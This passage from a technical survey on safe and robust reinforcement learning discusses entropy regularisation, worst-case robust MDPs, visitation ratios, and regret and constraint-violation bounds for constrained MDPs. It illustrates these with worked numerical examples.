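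This robustness differs from the kind in the pusher task. The pusher benefited from following varied routes, which it would lose by always taking the most likely action, whereas the pendulum keeps its distance from danger even when it acts without randomness. Massiani and colleagues prove that raising the entropy weight never lowers the total discounted entropy that the best safe policy collects, and that high enough penalties can replace a ban on unsafe actions. They have not proved that distance from danger always protects against noise, and the evidence that such policies withstand noise is experimental.

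### Why entropy helps in one case and harms in the other

In both studies, the agent favours states where many actions are acceptable. This makes it safer if the states with few acceptable actions are near a hazard and it can reach its goal another way. But the agent fails if it can only succeed by passing through those states, as a fast vehicle or a quadrotor must. The toy problem is a clear example, because the penalty of 20 on either side of the only successful choice makes the good state less attractive to a maximum-entropy agent. The hopper that stands still has the same problem in a milder form.

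The size of the penalty matters too. In the toy problem, the penalty for the bad state is 1, which is small enough for the entropy available there to outweigh it. An agent with α = 1 would prefer the good state if the penalty were more than about 1.33. With α = 2, the penalty would have to exceed about 3.65. Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern on the cliff grid, where a high enough entropy weight overcame any fixed penalty. A designer who raises the weight to gain robustness therefore has to raise the penalty as well, or the agent can become less safe.

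Robustness also depends on whether an agent keeps earning entropy bonuses after it fails. In the cliff grid, a failed agent stays in the cliff forever, where all four moves are available and none helps. With the grid's discount factor of 0.95, the bonuses there are worth up to 1.39/0.05, or about 28, times the entropy weight. In the pendulum and hopping tasks, failure ends the episode and the bonuses stop. Massiani and colleagues point out that ending the episode works as an additional penalty that grows automatically with the entropy weight. This penalty doesn't apply to a vehicle that has drifted off its path but can still drive around, because it keeps earning bonuses.

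### Noisy observations

Sensors can also be less accurate in use than in training, while the dynamics stay the same. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by having agents control two chaotic systems: the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves. They trained ten PPO agents at each of five entropy weights, including zero, with perfect observations. They then added noise to the agents' observations and measured how much the control cost rose relative to its noise-free level.

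On the Lorenz system, agents trained with a higher entropy weight generally lost less performance under noise. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, this held only up to an intermediate weight, and agents with the highest weight became more sensitive to noise again.

The entropy bonus in these experiments shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, and all the agents then trained on the same objective, so the benefit can't come from rewarding random actions at the end. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that early randomness leads training towards smoother policies, whose actions change less when the input changes slightly. As evidence, they multiplied together the sizes of the network's weight matrices, which gives an upper limit on how sharply its output can respond to its input. On the Lorenz system, this product fell as entropy rose. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation,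 it fell and then rose again at the highest weight on the bonus, as did the sensitivity to noise.

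## Can exploration alone prepare an agent for the worst case?

Maximum-entropy RL can make a policy less sensitive to changes in the environment, but the agent never identifies which change would reduce its return most. It has to do this in a robust MDP, where the objective is worst-case return. The main obstacle is support shift, in which the agent faces states that training never reaches. It cannot learn by trial and error what to do in those states, however well it explores.

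### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary Q-value is the reward for an action plus the average value of the next state. In a robust MDP, an imaginary adversary picks the next-state probabilities from the uncertainty set U, so the average becomes a worst case. For an episode of H steps, numbered by h, the robust Bellman equation is

$$Q_h(s,a)=R_h(s,a)+\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad V_h(s)=\max_a Q_h(s,a)$$

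The agent can solve the worst-case problem backwards from the last step because the adversary may choose separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Real changes are often linked, as when a worn motor weakens every movement, so assuming rectangularity tends to make the worst case look worse than it is.

When total variation distance defines the set, the adversary can move up to ρ of the probability from the best next states to the worst state anywhere in the problem. Suppose that in training an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 6, an average of 8. If some other state is worth 0 and ρ is 0.1, the worst case is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7. Lu and colleagues prove that this worst case always equals

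$$\max_{0\le\eta\le H}\Big\{\eta-\mathbb E_{P^*}\big[(\eta-V)_+\big]-\rho\,\big(\eta-\min_{s}V(s)\big)_+\Big\}$$

where P* stands for the training dynamics and (x)₊ is x or zero, whichever is larger. In the example, η = 10 gives 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Training data can supply everything in this formula except the lowest value of any state, because that state may never occur in training. A learner with a generative model could sample from it directly, but an agent that only interacts with its environment cannot.

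### A bad state that training never shows

Lu and colleagues show how much this matters with an example that has two states and three steps. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives none. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. In the bad state it would have two actions, A and B. One returns it to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. A is the better action in one version of the problem, and B is better in the other.

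Take p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1. On the last step, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. On the second step, the adversary makes the agent slip out of the good state with probability 0.1, so that state is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The adversary also lowers the chance of recovery by 0.1, so the bad state is worth 0.7 with the better action and 0.2 with the worse one. From the start, the robust value is therefore

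$$1+0.9\times1.9+0.1\times0.7=2.78$$

if the agent would choose correctly in the bad state, and 2.73 if it would not.

Let x be the probability that the agent's policy chooses A in the bad state. Its loss is ρ(p − q)(1 − x) in the first version and ρ(p − q)x in the second. Training looks identical in both versions, so x can't depend on which one the agent is in. The two losses always add up to ρ(p − q), or 0.05, so in at least one version the agent loses 0.025 or more per episode on average. Over K episodes,

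$$\text{Regret}(K)\;\ge\;\frac{\rho\,(p-q)}{2}\,K$$

in that version. The regret is at least 25 after 1,000 episodes and 25,000 after a million. Meanwhile the agent collects the full training return of 3 in every episode, so its scores give no sign of trouble.

A loss of 0.025 is less than 1% of the return, but it never shrinks. Lu and colleagues build longer problems from the same example and obtain a lower bound proportional to ρHK, so the agent loses a fixed share of the possible return in long episodes too. A generative model would make the problem easy, because trying each action ten times in the bad state would identify the better one about 99% of the time.

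The problem remains even if the agent can reach the bad state in training. If the training dynamics led there with probability 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the episode length, an agent with 20-step episodes would reach it about once in a million steps. The agent would eventually learn the right action, but the time needed would grow exponentially with H.

This is consistent with the evidence that Explore-Go helps in mazes the agent could not have reached. Those mazes resembled the training mazes, so a neural network could apply what it had learned. In the two-state example, the good state gives no information about which action works in the bad one.

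### A state where no action helps

To avoid the obstacle, Lu and colleagues assume that at least one state has a robust value of zero. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so zero is the lowest value possible. The simplest example is a fail state, such as a broken robot, where the agent earns nothing and can't leave. The condition also covers a state that leads to a rewarding one with probability ρ or less in training, because the adversary can reduce that probability to zero.

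With this condition, the missing number in the formula is known to be zero. The agent also doesn't need to learn what to do in the zero-value state, since no action there would help. Lu and colleagues prove that the worst case is then equivalent to a milder one, in which the adversary can make each transition at most 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training and the result is multiplied by 1 − ρ. In the example with values of 10 and 6, the probability of the state worth 6 rises from 0.5 to 0.556, and the result is 0.9 × (0.556 × 6 + 0.444 × 10) = 7, as before. In the milder problem, states that are impossible in training stay impossible.

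The condition makes learning possible partly by changing what the agent has to learn. Suppose a designer adds a dead state with no reward to the two-state example. The adversary now prefers to send the agent there, and the robust value is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 whatever the agent would do in the bad state, so the agent's regret disappears. But if the real environment led to the bad state, the agent wouldn't know how to recover. The guarantee of 2.71 would hold, but the agent could miss a better return.

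Lu and colleagues' application, inventory control, involves the same choice. A shop orders stock each period without knowing demand, which may differ from demand in the training data. If unfilled orders pass a set limit, the model enters a fail state and every remaining period incurs the maximum cost. This meets the condition but prevents the agent from learning how to recover from a severe backlog.

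### How OPROVI-TV explores

Lu and colleagues' algorithm for problems that meet the condition is called OPROVI-TV. It repeats three steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the training dynamics from counts of past transitions.
2. Work backwards through the robust Bellman equation, with the lowest value set to zero. Add a bonus to each Q-value to get an optimistic estimate, and subtract it to get a pessimistic one.
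3. Play one episode in the training environment, always taking the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and store the new data.

The main part of the bonus is proportional to √(variance/N), where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and the variance measures how much the next state's value varies. It works like the upper-confidence bonus for an ordinary agent, except that the agent adds it to a worst-case value. The pessimistic estimates affect the agent's choice of action only indirectly, by helping set the size of the bonus.

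Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes that OPROVI-TV needs to find a policy within ε of the best robust value is at most

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\cdot\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With ρ = 0, this matches the best possible rate for an ordinary MDP. For larger ρ, it has the same form as the best known result for a learner with a generative model. Under the condition, then, an agent that has to explore for itself is at little disadvantage.

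### Why a larger radius can need less data

According to this bound, preparing for bigger changes takes fewer episodes. With H = 100, the first factor is 100 at ρ = 0 and 10 at ρ = 0.1. The reason is that the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ on every step, wherever the agent is, so being in a good state is an advantage for only about 1/ρ steps. Lu and colleagues prove that the values of any two states differ by at most

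$$\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}$$

which is just under 10 here, compared with 100 in an ordinary MDP. A mistake about where an action leads therefore costs less. The bound that Liu, Wang and Xu, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtain for dynamics described by a set of features also falls as the radius grows.

The advantage depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. At ρ = 0.1, the highest possible robust return is also about 10 instead of 100, so an error of 0.1 is 1% of that maximum rather than 0.1%. To get the same percentage error in both cases, the designer has to make ε ten times smaller at ρ = 0.1, and the bound is then ten times larger than for the ordinary MDP.

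### How exploratory is the training environment?

Many problems have no state of zero robust value. For these, what matters is how often training happens to visit the states that the worst case would make important. To measure this, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, define the supremal visitation ratio:

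$$C_{vr}=\max_{\text{policy, step, state}}\;\frac{\Pr(\text{state at that step}\mid\text{worst dynamics})}{\Pr(\text{state at that step}\mid\text{training dynamics})}$$

Both probabilities are for an agent following the policy in question, and the worst dynamics are the worst ones for that policy. In the two-state example, the agent never enters the bad state in training, so the ratio is infinite. If it entered the bad state 1% of the time in training, the adversary could raise this to 11%, and the ratio would be 11. If it did so once in 10,000 times, the ratio would be 1,001.

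For total variation sets, the number of episodes that their algorithm, ORBIT, needs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{C_{vr}\,S^3AH^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

so the bound is 91 times larger with the rarer slips. ORBIT, like OPROVI-TV, adds a bonus to worst-case estimates, but it does not assume a zero-value state. He and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there are problems in which regret is at least proportional to √(C_vr K). The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on how regret depends on the ratio and on the number of episodes, though not on the numbers of states, actions and steps. In their hardest examples the ratio is 2²ᴬ, which is about a million with ten actions.

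A low ratio is enough for efficient learning, but not every problem needs one. For example, the ratio is infinite if training never reaches a fail state but the adversary can send the agent there. OPROVI-TV can still learn efficiently in this case because the agent has no useful choice to make in the fail state.

He and colleagues tested the effect in a small problem with six states, ten actions and three steps, where they could set the ratio directly. With the number of episodes fixed, the learned policy fell further behind the best one as the ratio rose. In another small problem, they trained ordinary and robust agents and then changed the dynamics. The ordinary agent's return dropped sharply, and all the robust agents beat it once the change exceeded 0.6. The robust agents also did better in most tests on Frozen Lake, a game where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into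 holes. In the standard version a hole is a fail state, so the game is not a demanding test of whether an agent can learn to recover.

### Do other uncertainty sets avoid the problem?

Total variation lets the adversary use transitions that never happen in training. Two other common measures, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences, rule this out because they depend on the ratio between the new probability and the old one. In the two-state example, a set defined by either divergence would contain only the training dynamics for the good state, so the agent would have no regret but also no protection against slipping.

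Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, go further and state that rarely visited states cause no difficulty with these sets. For a chi-squared set of radius σ, they give a bound on the number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{H^5(1+\sigma)SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

with no fail state and no condition on how exploratory the training environment is. This conflicts with He and colleagues' lower bound, which also covers chi-squared sets.

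A simple example suggests that He and colleagues are right. An agent follows a path with 20 forks, and its actions make no difference until the end. At each fork, chance either keeps it on the path or sends it to a safe place that pays 1 on every remaining step, with equal probability. At the end of the path, one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The chi-squared divergence between a fair coin and a certain outcome is

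$$\tfrac12(2-1)^2+\tfrac12(0-1)^2=1$$

so with a radius of 1 the adversary can keep the agent on the path at every fork. The robust value is then 1 or 0, depending only on the final choice. Training reaches that choice about once in a million episodes. Each extra fork doubles the number of episodes needed, whereas the bound grows only as a power of the path's length, so it can't hold here as stated.

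Ghosh, Atia and Wang's bound for KL sets doesn't have this problem, because it contains a factor of exp(2H²). But that factor is about 5 × 10²¹ even for episodes of five steps. The three published their work in March 2026 as *ORVIT*, whose abstract still describes the assumptions as minimal and the algorithm as near-optimal. *ORVIT* reports good results on Frozen Lake and a gambling problem, and these don't depend on the disputed bound.

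### Caution that fades as data accumulate

The bonuses in OPROVI-TV and ORBIT are largest at the start, when the agent knows least. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, object that the agent may therefore act in ways that aren't robust while it learns a robust policy. They want it to be cautious early on and to explore more later. They use "robustness" in a different sense, however, because their environment never changes and the risk is that the agent misjudges it from too little data.

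Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. For each action, the posterior gives a range of possible average values for the next state. The agent picks one point in that range, the α-quantile, and uses it in the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\;\mathrm{quantile}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

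Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0, and the agent has seen each outcome twice. With a uniform prior over the dynamics, the 0.1-quantile of the action's expected value is 2.5 and the 0.9-quantile is 7.5. Using the low quantile makes the agent avoid the action, and using the high one makes it explore. After 200 outcomes of each kind, the two quantiles are 4.7 and 5.3, so the choice of quantile hardly matters. Song and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and quantile, the typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows.

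Their algorithm, AQ-BRMDP, changes the quantile during learning. In round k it uses

$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\Big\{1-\delta\,r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k},\;\alpha_{\min}\Big\}$$

where r is the number of visits to the state-action pair divided by the average over all pairs, and δ sets the strength of the caution. With δ = 1 and a minimum of 0.2, the quantiles are:

| Round | Pair with average visits | Pair with a tenth of the average |
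|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

By design, the agent becomes less cautious over time. But if visits are already uneven after ten rounds, it is optimistic about the actions it knows least about. A larger δ would keep it cautious for longer but raise the bound on regret. That bound applies to regret averaged over the environments the agent considered possible at the start, and it grows as √T over T steps.

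Song and colleagues compared AQ-BRMDP with fixed-quantile agents and with posterior sampling, which draws one possible environment at a time and acts as if it were real. In RiverSwim, an agent must swim against a current to reach a distant reward. With ten states, the fixed-quantile agents (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) all stayed near the start, where the reward is tiny. AQ-BRMDP reached the far end more often and had lower regret than posterior sampling.

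Another test used a modified Frozen Lake in which a tempting shortcut led to a hole 70% or 90% of the time. An agent in a hole had only a 20% chance of getting out on each step. All the quantile methods had lower regret than posterior sampling there. A fixed quantile of 0.3 generally beat the less cautious 0.5, but the more cautious 0.1 could do worse than 0.3.

This kind of caution wouldn't solve the two-state example. After 21 steps without a slip, an agent using the 0.1-quantile allows for a slip probability of just under 10%, and after 1,000 steps it allows for only 0.2%. The method protects an agent from its ignorance of the present environment but offers no lasting protection against later changes to that environment.

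### Which assumptions can a practitioner check?

A designer can often check for a zero-value state by looking at how the task defines failure and reward. A breakdown that ends all further reward leads to such a state if no reward is negative. In the inventory problem, Lu and colleagues keep rewards non-negative by defining the reward as 1 minus the cost divided by the highest possible cost. In the five-by-five grid, however, each ordinary move gives a reward of −0.04. A failure that ended the episode there would also stop these negative rewards, so it might not be the worst outcome.

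The visitation ratio is much harder to check. If a state hasn't appeared in 10,000 episodes, the probability of reaching it in an episode could be between zero and about 0.0003, at 95% confidence. If the worst dynamics would lead the agent there in a tenth of episodes, the ratio is at least about 330 and may be infinite. A designer can therefore use data to detect a high ratio, but showing that the ratio is low would require ruling out such cases for every state and every policy, which takes a good model of the dynamics.

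Some results also assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible. A designer may know this from how the system works. For example, a shop's stock can't fall by more than the day's demand. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) assumes this knowledge for two-player games, and its bound on the number of samples is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of reaching a relevant state and action. That probability is as hard to measure as the visitation ratio.

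Training data alone can't determine the right radius, because the radius describes how far the real environment will differ from training. Past changes can offer a guide. For example, a shop could measure how much the distribution of demand has moved from year to year, and Lu and colleagues prove that the inventory dynamics change by no more than demand does in total variation. But if next year may be unlike any year on record, past changes give only a lower limit on what to prepare for.

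If a simulator can start an episode in any state, the designer does not need to rely on a zero-value state or a low visitation ratio. The agent can practise directly in a bad state, provided someone has thought to include that state and modelled its dynamics correctly.

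## What does it cost to obey a constraint while learning?

In the results so far, the agent could try anything during training, and a bad choice only lowered its return or wasted data. A cost budget restricts what it may try. Some of the resulting loss in reward would remain even if the agent knew everything. In the earlier example of a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 under a limit of 0.3, the best permitted policy earns 0.3 per decision instead of 1. Regret excludes this loss and measures only the further loss from having to learn within the budget. That further loss depends on when and how strictly the budget applies.

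### Four ways to obey a budget

Let the budget, written τ from here on, be 2 per episode. Policy A costs 1 on average and returns 4, policy B costs 3 and returns 8, and the best permitted policy, C, costs 2 and returns 6. An agent that alternates between A and B for 100 episodes exceeds the budget in 50 of them, although its average cost is exactly 2 and its average return exactly 6. Whether it has obeyed the constraint depends on the guarantee:

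| Guarantee | What it limits | The alternating agent |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of training | Cost of the final policy | Passes if it finally returns C |
| On average over training | Sum of cost minus budget (weak) | Passes, with a total of 0 |
| In most episodes | Sum of the overruns alone (strong) | Fails, with a total of 50 |
| In every episode | Cost of each policy used | Fails whenever it uses B |

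Over K episodes, the weak and strong totals are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_{\text{cost}}(\pi_k)-\tau\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;J_{\text{cost}}(\pi_k)-\tau\big\}$$

Each episode with A adds −1 to the weak total and 0 to the strong one. Reward regret also has a weak and a strong form. B returns 2 more than C and A returns 2 less than C, so the agent's weak reward regret is 0 and its strong reward regret is 100. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that weak regret lets overly safe driving in one episode make up for hitting a wall in the previous one.

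A weak bound is still useful for judging the policy returned after training. Many algorithms return a mixture policy, which picks one of the training policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. Its expected cost is the average cost over training, so if the weak total grows more slowly than K, the mixture's overrun shrinks towards zero as K grows.

A strong bound also limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. For example, if the strong total is at most 2√K, no more than 20√K episodes can exceed the budget by 0.1 or more. That is 20% of episodes when K is 10,000 and 2% when K is a million.

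### Why agents swing between safe and unsafe policies

Weak guarantees are common because of how the most widely used algorithms work. Primal-dual algorithms turn the constraint into a price λ and have the agent maximise its reward minus λ times its cost. The price rises after an episode over budget and falls after one under budget:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{cost}-\tau)\big\}$$

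where η is the step size. Consider the example with the limit of 0.3, and let the agent respond to each price with its best policy. Below a price of 1 it always takes the risky action, and above 1 it never does. Each risky episode raises the price by 0.7η and each safe one lowers it by 0.3η, so the agent ends up taking the risk in three episodes out of ten. Its average cost is right, but it goes on breaking the limit in 30% of episodes for ever. A smaller step size does not change that share.

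Müller and colleagues dampen these swings by adding an entropy bonus for the policy and a penalty on large Lagrange multipliers. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the agent's best response is a Boltzmann policy that takes the risky action 30% of the time when the multiplier is about 1.085, so the multiplier can settle. The added terms distort the solution slightly, so their weight has to be smaller when more episodes are planned.

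The resulting algorithm's strong totals for both reward and cost grow no faster than K^0.93. This answered whether a primal-dual algorithm could have any strong bound that grows more slowly than K, which Efroni and colleagues had left open in 2020. At this rate, however, halving the average overrun takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound proportional to √K.

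In a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps, Müller and colleagues' algorithm settled near the constraint limit, while the ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept moving back and forth across it. The ordinary algorithm did better on weak regret. The researchers chose the settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

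*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) gives a much better bound on cost. Its algorithm tightens the budget by a buffer that shrinks over time, which keeps the strong cost total nearly constant as training continues. However, a tighter budget reduces reward, and the buffer shrinks slowly, in proportion to t^(−1/6) apart from a logarithmic factor. After a million episodes, it is still about a tenth of its original size.

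### How a budget caps exploration

Without other information, an agent can only discover that an unfamiliar action is unsafe by trying it. It therefore needs a safe baseline policy to stay within budget from the first episode onward. The cost of that baseline determines how much the agent can explore.

Suppose the baseline costs c₀ per episode. Each of the H steps costs at most 1, so an untested policy could cost up to H. At the start of each episode, the agent runs the untested policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise. To be sure of staying within the budget, it needs

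$$(1-p)\,c_0+pH\le\tau,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{\tau-c_0}{H-c_0}$$

With H = 10, τ = 2 and c₀ = 1, the agent can run the untested policy in one episode out of nine. If the baseline cost c₀ is 1.9 instead, the agent can run it in only one out of 81. Observing the untested policy 100 times takes about 900 episodes in the first case and 8,100 in the second.

This protection holds only in expectation. When the untested policy runs, it may cost 10, five times the budget. The agent still satisfies the constraint in every episode, because the random choice is part of its policy. If it instead ran the untested policy every ninth episode, its average cost would be the same, but it could break the constraint each time that policy ran.

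The cap rises as the agent learns. Once the agent is confident that the new policy's cost is at most 4, it can replace H with 4, which raises the cap from 1/9 to 1/3. Once it is confident that the cost is at most 2, the cap disappears.

The agent may also be unsure of the baseline's cost. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, cover this case for a problem with a single step. Their constraint is a minimum on a benefit, but it translates directly into costs. Let ξ = τ − c₀ be the safety margin, and let w₀ and w* be the uncertainty about the cost of the baseline and of the best permitted policy. The agent can then safely use the best policy with a probability of at least

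$$\frac{\xi-w_0}{\xi-w_0+w^*}$$

With ξ = 1, w₀ = 0 and w* = 8, the share is 1/9 again, since 8 is the gap between the budget of 2 and the highest possible cost of 10. It rises to 44% with w₀ = 0.2 and w* = 1, and to 91% with w₀ = 0.02 and w* = 0.1. While w₀ is larger than ξ, the agent cannot yet confirm that even the baseline is safe enough to allow it to run anything else, so it runs only the baseline and collects data. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of these baseline runs grows only logarithmically with K, but is also proportional to 1/ξ².

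A budget can limit random moves within an episode too. If costs are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, acting at random with probability ε₀ on t of the steps changes the expected cost by at most ε₀t. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, subtract this amount from the budget in advance. In one of their algorithms, up to two steps per episode each have a probability ε₀ of a random move, with ε₀ set to a sixth of the baseline's margin. If the margin is 0.1, that probability is about 1.7%.

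### Optimism or pessimism about costs

The agent also needs a rule for deciding whether to try a policy whose cost it doesn't know exactly. Suppose it estimates a policy's cost at 1.5, give or take 1, and the budget is 2. An agent that is optimistic about cost assumes 0.5 and tries the policy, while a pessimistic one assumes 2.5 and doesn't. Both are optimistic about reward, because that makes them explore.

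Efroni and colleagues' main algorithm, OptCMDP, is optimistic about both the reward and the constraint. It considers every constrained MDP that fits the data so far and runs the best policy for the most favourable one. The true MDP is among them with high probability, so there is always a policy that appears to satisfy the constraint. If that policy actually violates the constraint, running it produces the data that rule it out. The agent doesn't need a safe baseline policy to start from, but it violates the constraint while it learns.

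OptCMDP finds each policy by linear programming, which maximises a linear objective under linear limits. It chooses how often to visit each state-action pair instead of applying a weighted penalty to cost. It can therefore directly find a policy that takes a risky action 30% of the time. Its bounds hold for the strong totals.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Before each episode, their algorithm OptPess-LP does the following:

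1. Estimate rewards, costs and dynamics from past episodes.
2. Add a bonus to each reward estimate and a penalty to each cost estimate. Both are proportional to 1/√N, where N counts past visits to that state and action.
3. If the baseline's estimated cost, with penalties, is at least halfway from c₀ to τ, run the baseline.
4. Otherwise, consider all policies whose estimated cost, with penalties, is within the budget. Run the one with the highest optimistic return.

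With high probability, every policy the agent uses satisfies the constraint. But pessimism can exclude the best policy for a long time. Liu and colleagues compensate with a larger reward bonus, part of which is proportional to 1/(τ − c₀). The bonus makes some permitted mixture of the baseline and the best policy look at least as good as the best policy alone, so the agent keeps moving towards that policy.

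The constants needed for the proof are far too conservative for practical use. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, a margin of 1 and 95% confidence over a billion planned episodes, even a baseline that follows the same path every time would have to run about 140 million times before step 3 let the agent try anything else. With a margin of 0.1, it would take roughly 100 times as long. A practical version would use smaller penalties and lose the formal guarantee.

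Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for designers who know the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It uses optimistic cost estimates and tightens the budget by a shrinking buffer. Its weak total overrun, in which safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones, stays below a constant however long training lasts. The 2026 result on near-constant violation uses the same kind of buffer to limit the strong total.

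Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL algorithm also uses pessimistic cost estimates. It divides training into blocks of increasing length and runs the baseline for the same number of steps at the start of each, so the baseline takes up 10% of the tenth block and 1% of the hundredth.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. As before, S and A count states and actions, and T counts steps.

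| Algorithm | Assumed in advance | Reward regret | Cost above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues | A permitted policy exists | H²√(S³AK) | H²√(S³AK), strong |
| C-UCRL, by Zheng and Ratliff | Known dynamics, safe baseline | T^(3/4) | None |
| OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues | Safe baseline and its cost | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀) | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual, by Liu and colleagues | Cost of a strictly safe policy | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀) | Constant, weak |
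| Regularised primal-dual, by Müller and colleagues | A strictly safe policy exists | K^0.93, strong | K^0.93, strong |

Under C-UCRL's bound, halving the average loss takes 16 times as many steps, compared with four times as many episodes under OptPess-LP's. The two bounds are not directly comparable, though, because C-UCRL's is for the long-run average reward.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lowers the regret bound for agents that never break the budget by using more precise bonuses and penalties. Its bound is proportional to √(S²AH⁵K) divided by the margin, which is a tenth of OptPess-LP's when there are ten states and ten steps.

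Kitamura and colleagues extended the guarantee to problems with too many states to list, provided that the dynamics, rewards and costs are linear in d known features. Their regret bound is proportional to √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ and does not depend on the number of states. The best previous algorithm for such problems broke the constraint during learning and needed computing time proportional to K^H.

### Why a small safety margin is expensive

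Except for C-UCRL's, the bounds for agents that never break the budget are explicitly divided by the safety margin. With a budget of 2, raising the baseline's cost from 1 to 1.9 shrinks the margin from 1 to 0.1 and makes these bounds ten times larger. The agent then needs 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

A choice between two actions shows why. The budget is an average cost of 0.5 per decision. The baseline action earns nothing and costs 0.4, while a new action earns 1 and costs either 0 or 1, with an unknown average. After 10,000 trials, the agent knows that average to within about 0.01. If its estimate is 0.50, the true average could be 0.51, so to be sure of staying within budget it can take the new action at most 0.1/0.11, or 91%, of the time. If the true average is in fact 0.50, the agent could have taken the new action every time, so it gives up 9% of the reward.

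If the baseline's cost were 0.49, the agent could take the new action only half the time. The uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so for large K the total loss grows roughly as √K divided by the margin.

Kitamura and colleagues call it an open question whether an agent that never exceeds the budget could have regret proportional to √K without the factor of 1/ξ. The example suggests that it could not, at least in general. In K trials, no agent can reliably distinguish a cost of 0.50 from one that is higher by much less than 1/√K, so an agent that must stay within the budget has to limit how often it takes the new action in both cases. An agent that may exceed the budget by 0.01 can take the new action every time.

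The same difference affects how much data an agent needs to find a good final policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two targets. Both require a return within ε of the best permitted policy. Relaxed feasibility lets the final policy exceed the budget by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no overrun. For an agent with a generative model, the numbers of samples needed are proportional to

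$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}$$

where γ is the discount factor and ζ is the largest safety margin that any policy has. The relaxed rate is the same as for a problem with no constraint at all. The strict rate is higher by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). With γ = 0.9, this is 100 for a margin of 1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.1. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm could not close the gap.

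The gap arises because strict feasibility requires more precise cost estimates. Suppose each episode has H steps and the algorithm tightens the budget by Δ to allow for errors in these estimates. It can meet the tighter budget by replacing the best policy with the safest one in a share Δ/ζ of episodes, which lowers the return by at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss below ε/2, Δ can be no larger than εζ/(2H). With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the limit is 0.005. Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm can use a tolerance of ε/2, or 0.05. Strict feasibility therefore requires cost estimates that are ten times as precise, which takes 100 times as much data.

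Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove corresponding rates for an agent that has to explore for itself:

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}$$

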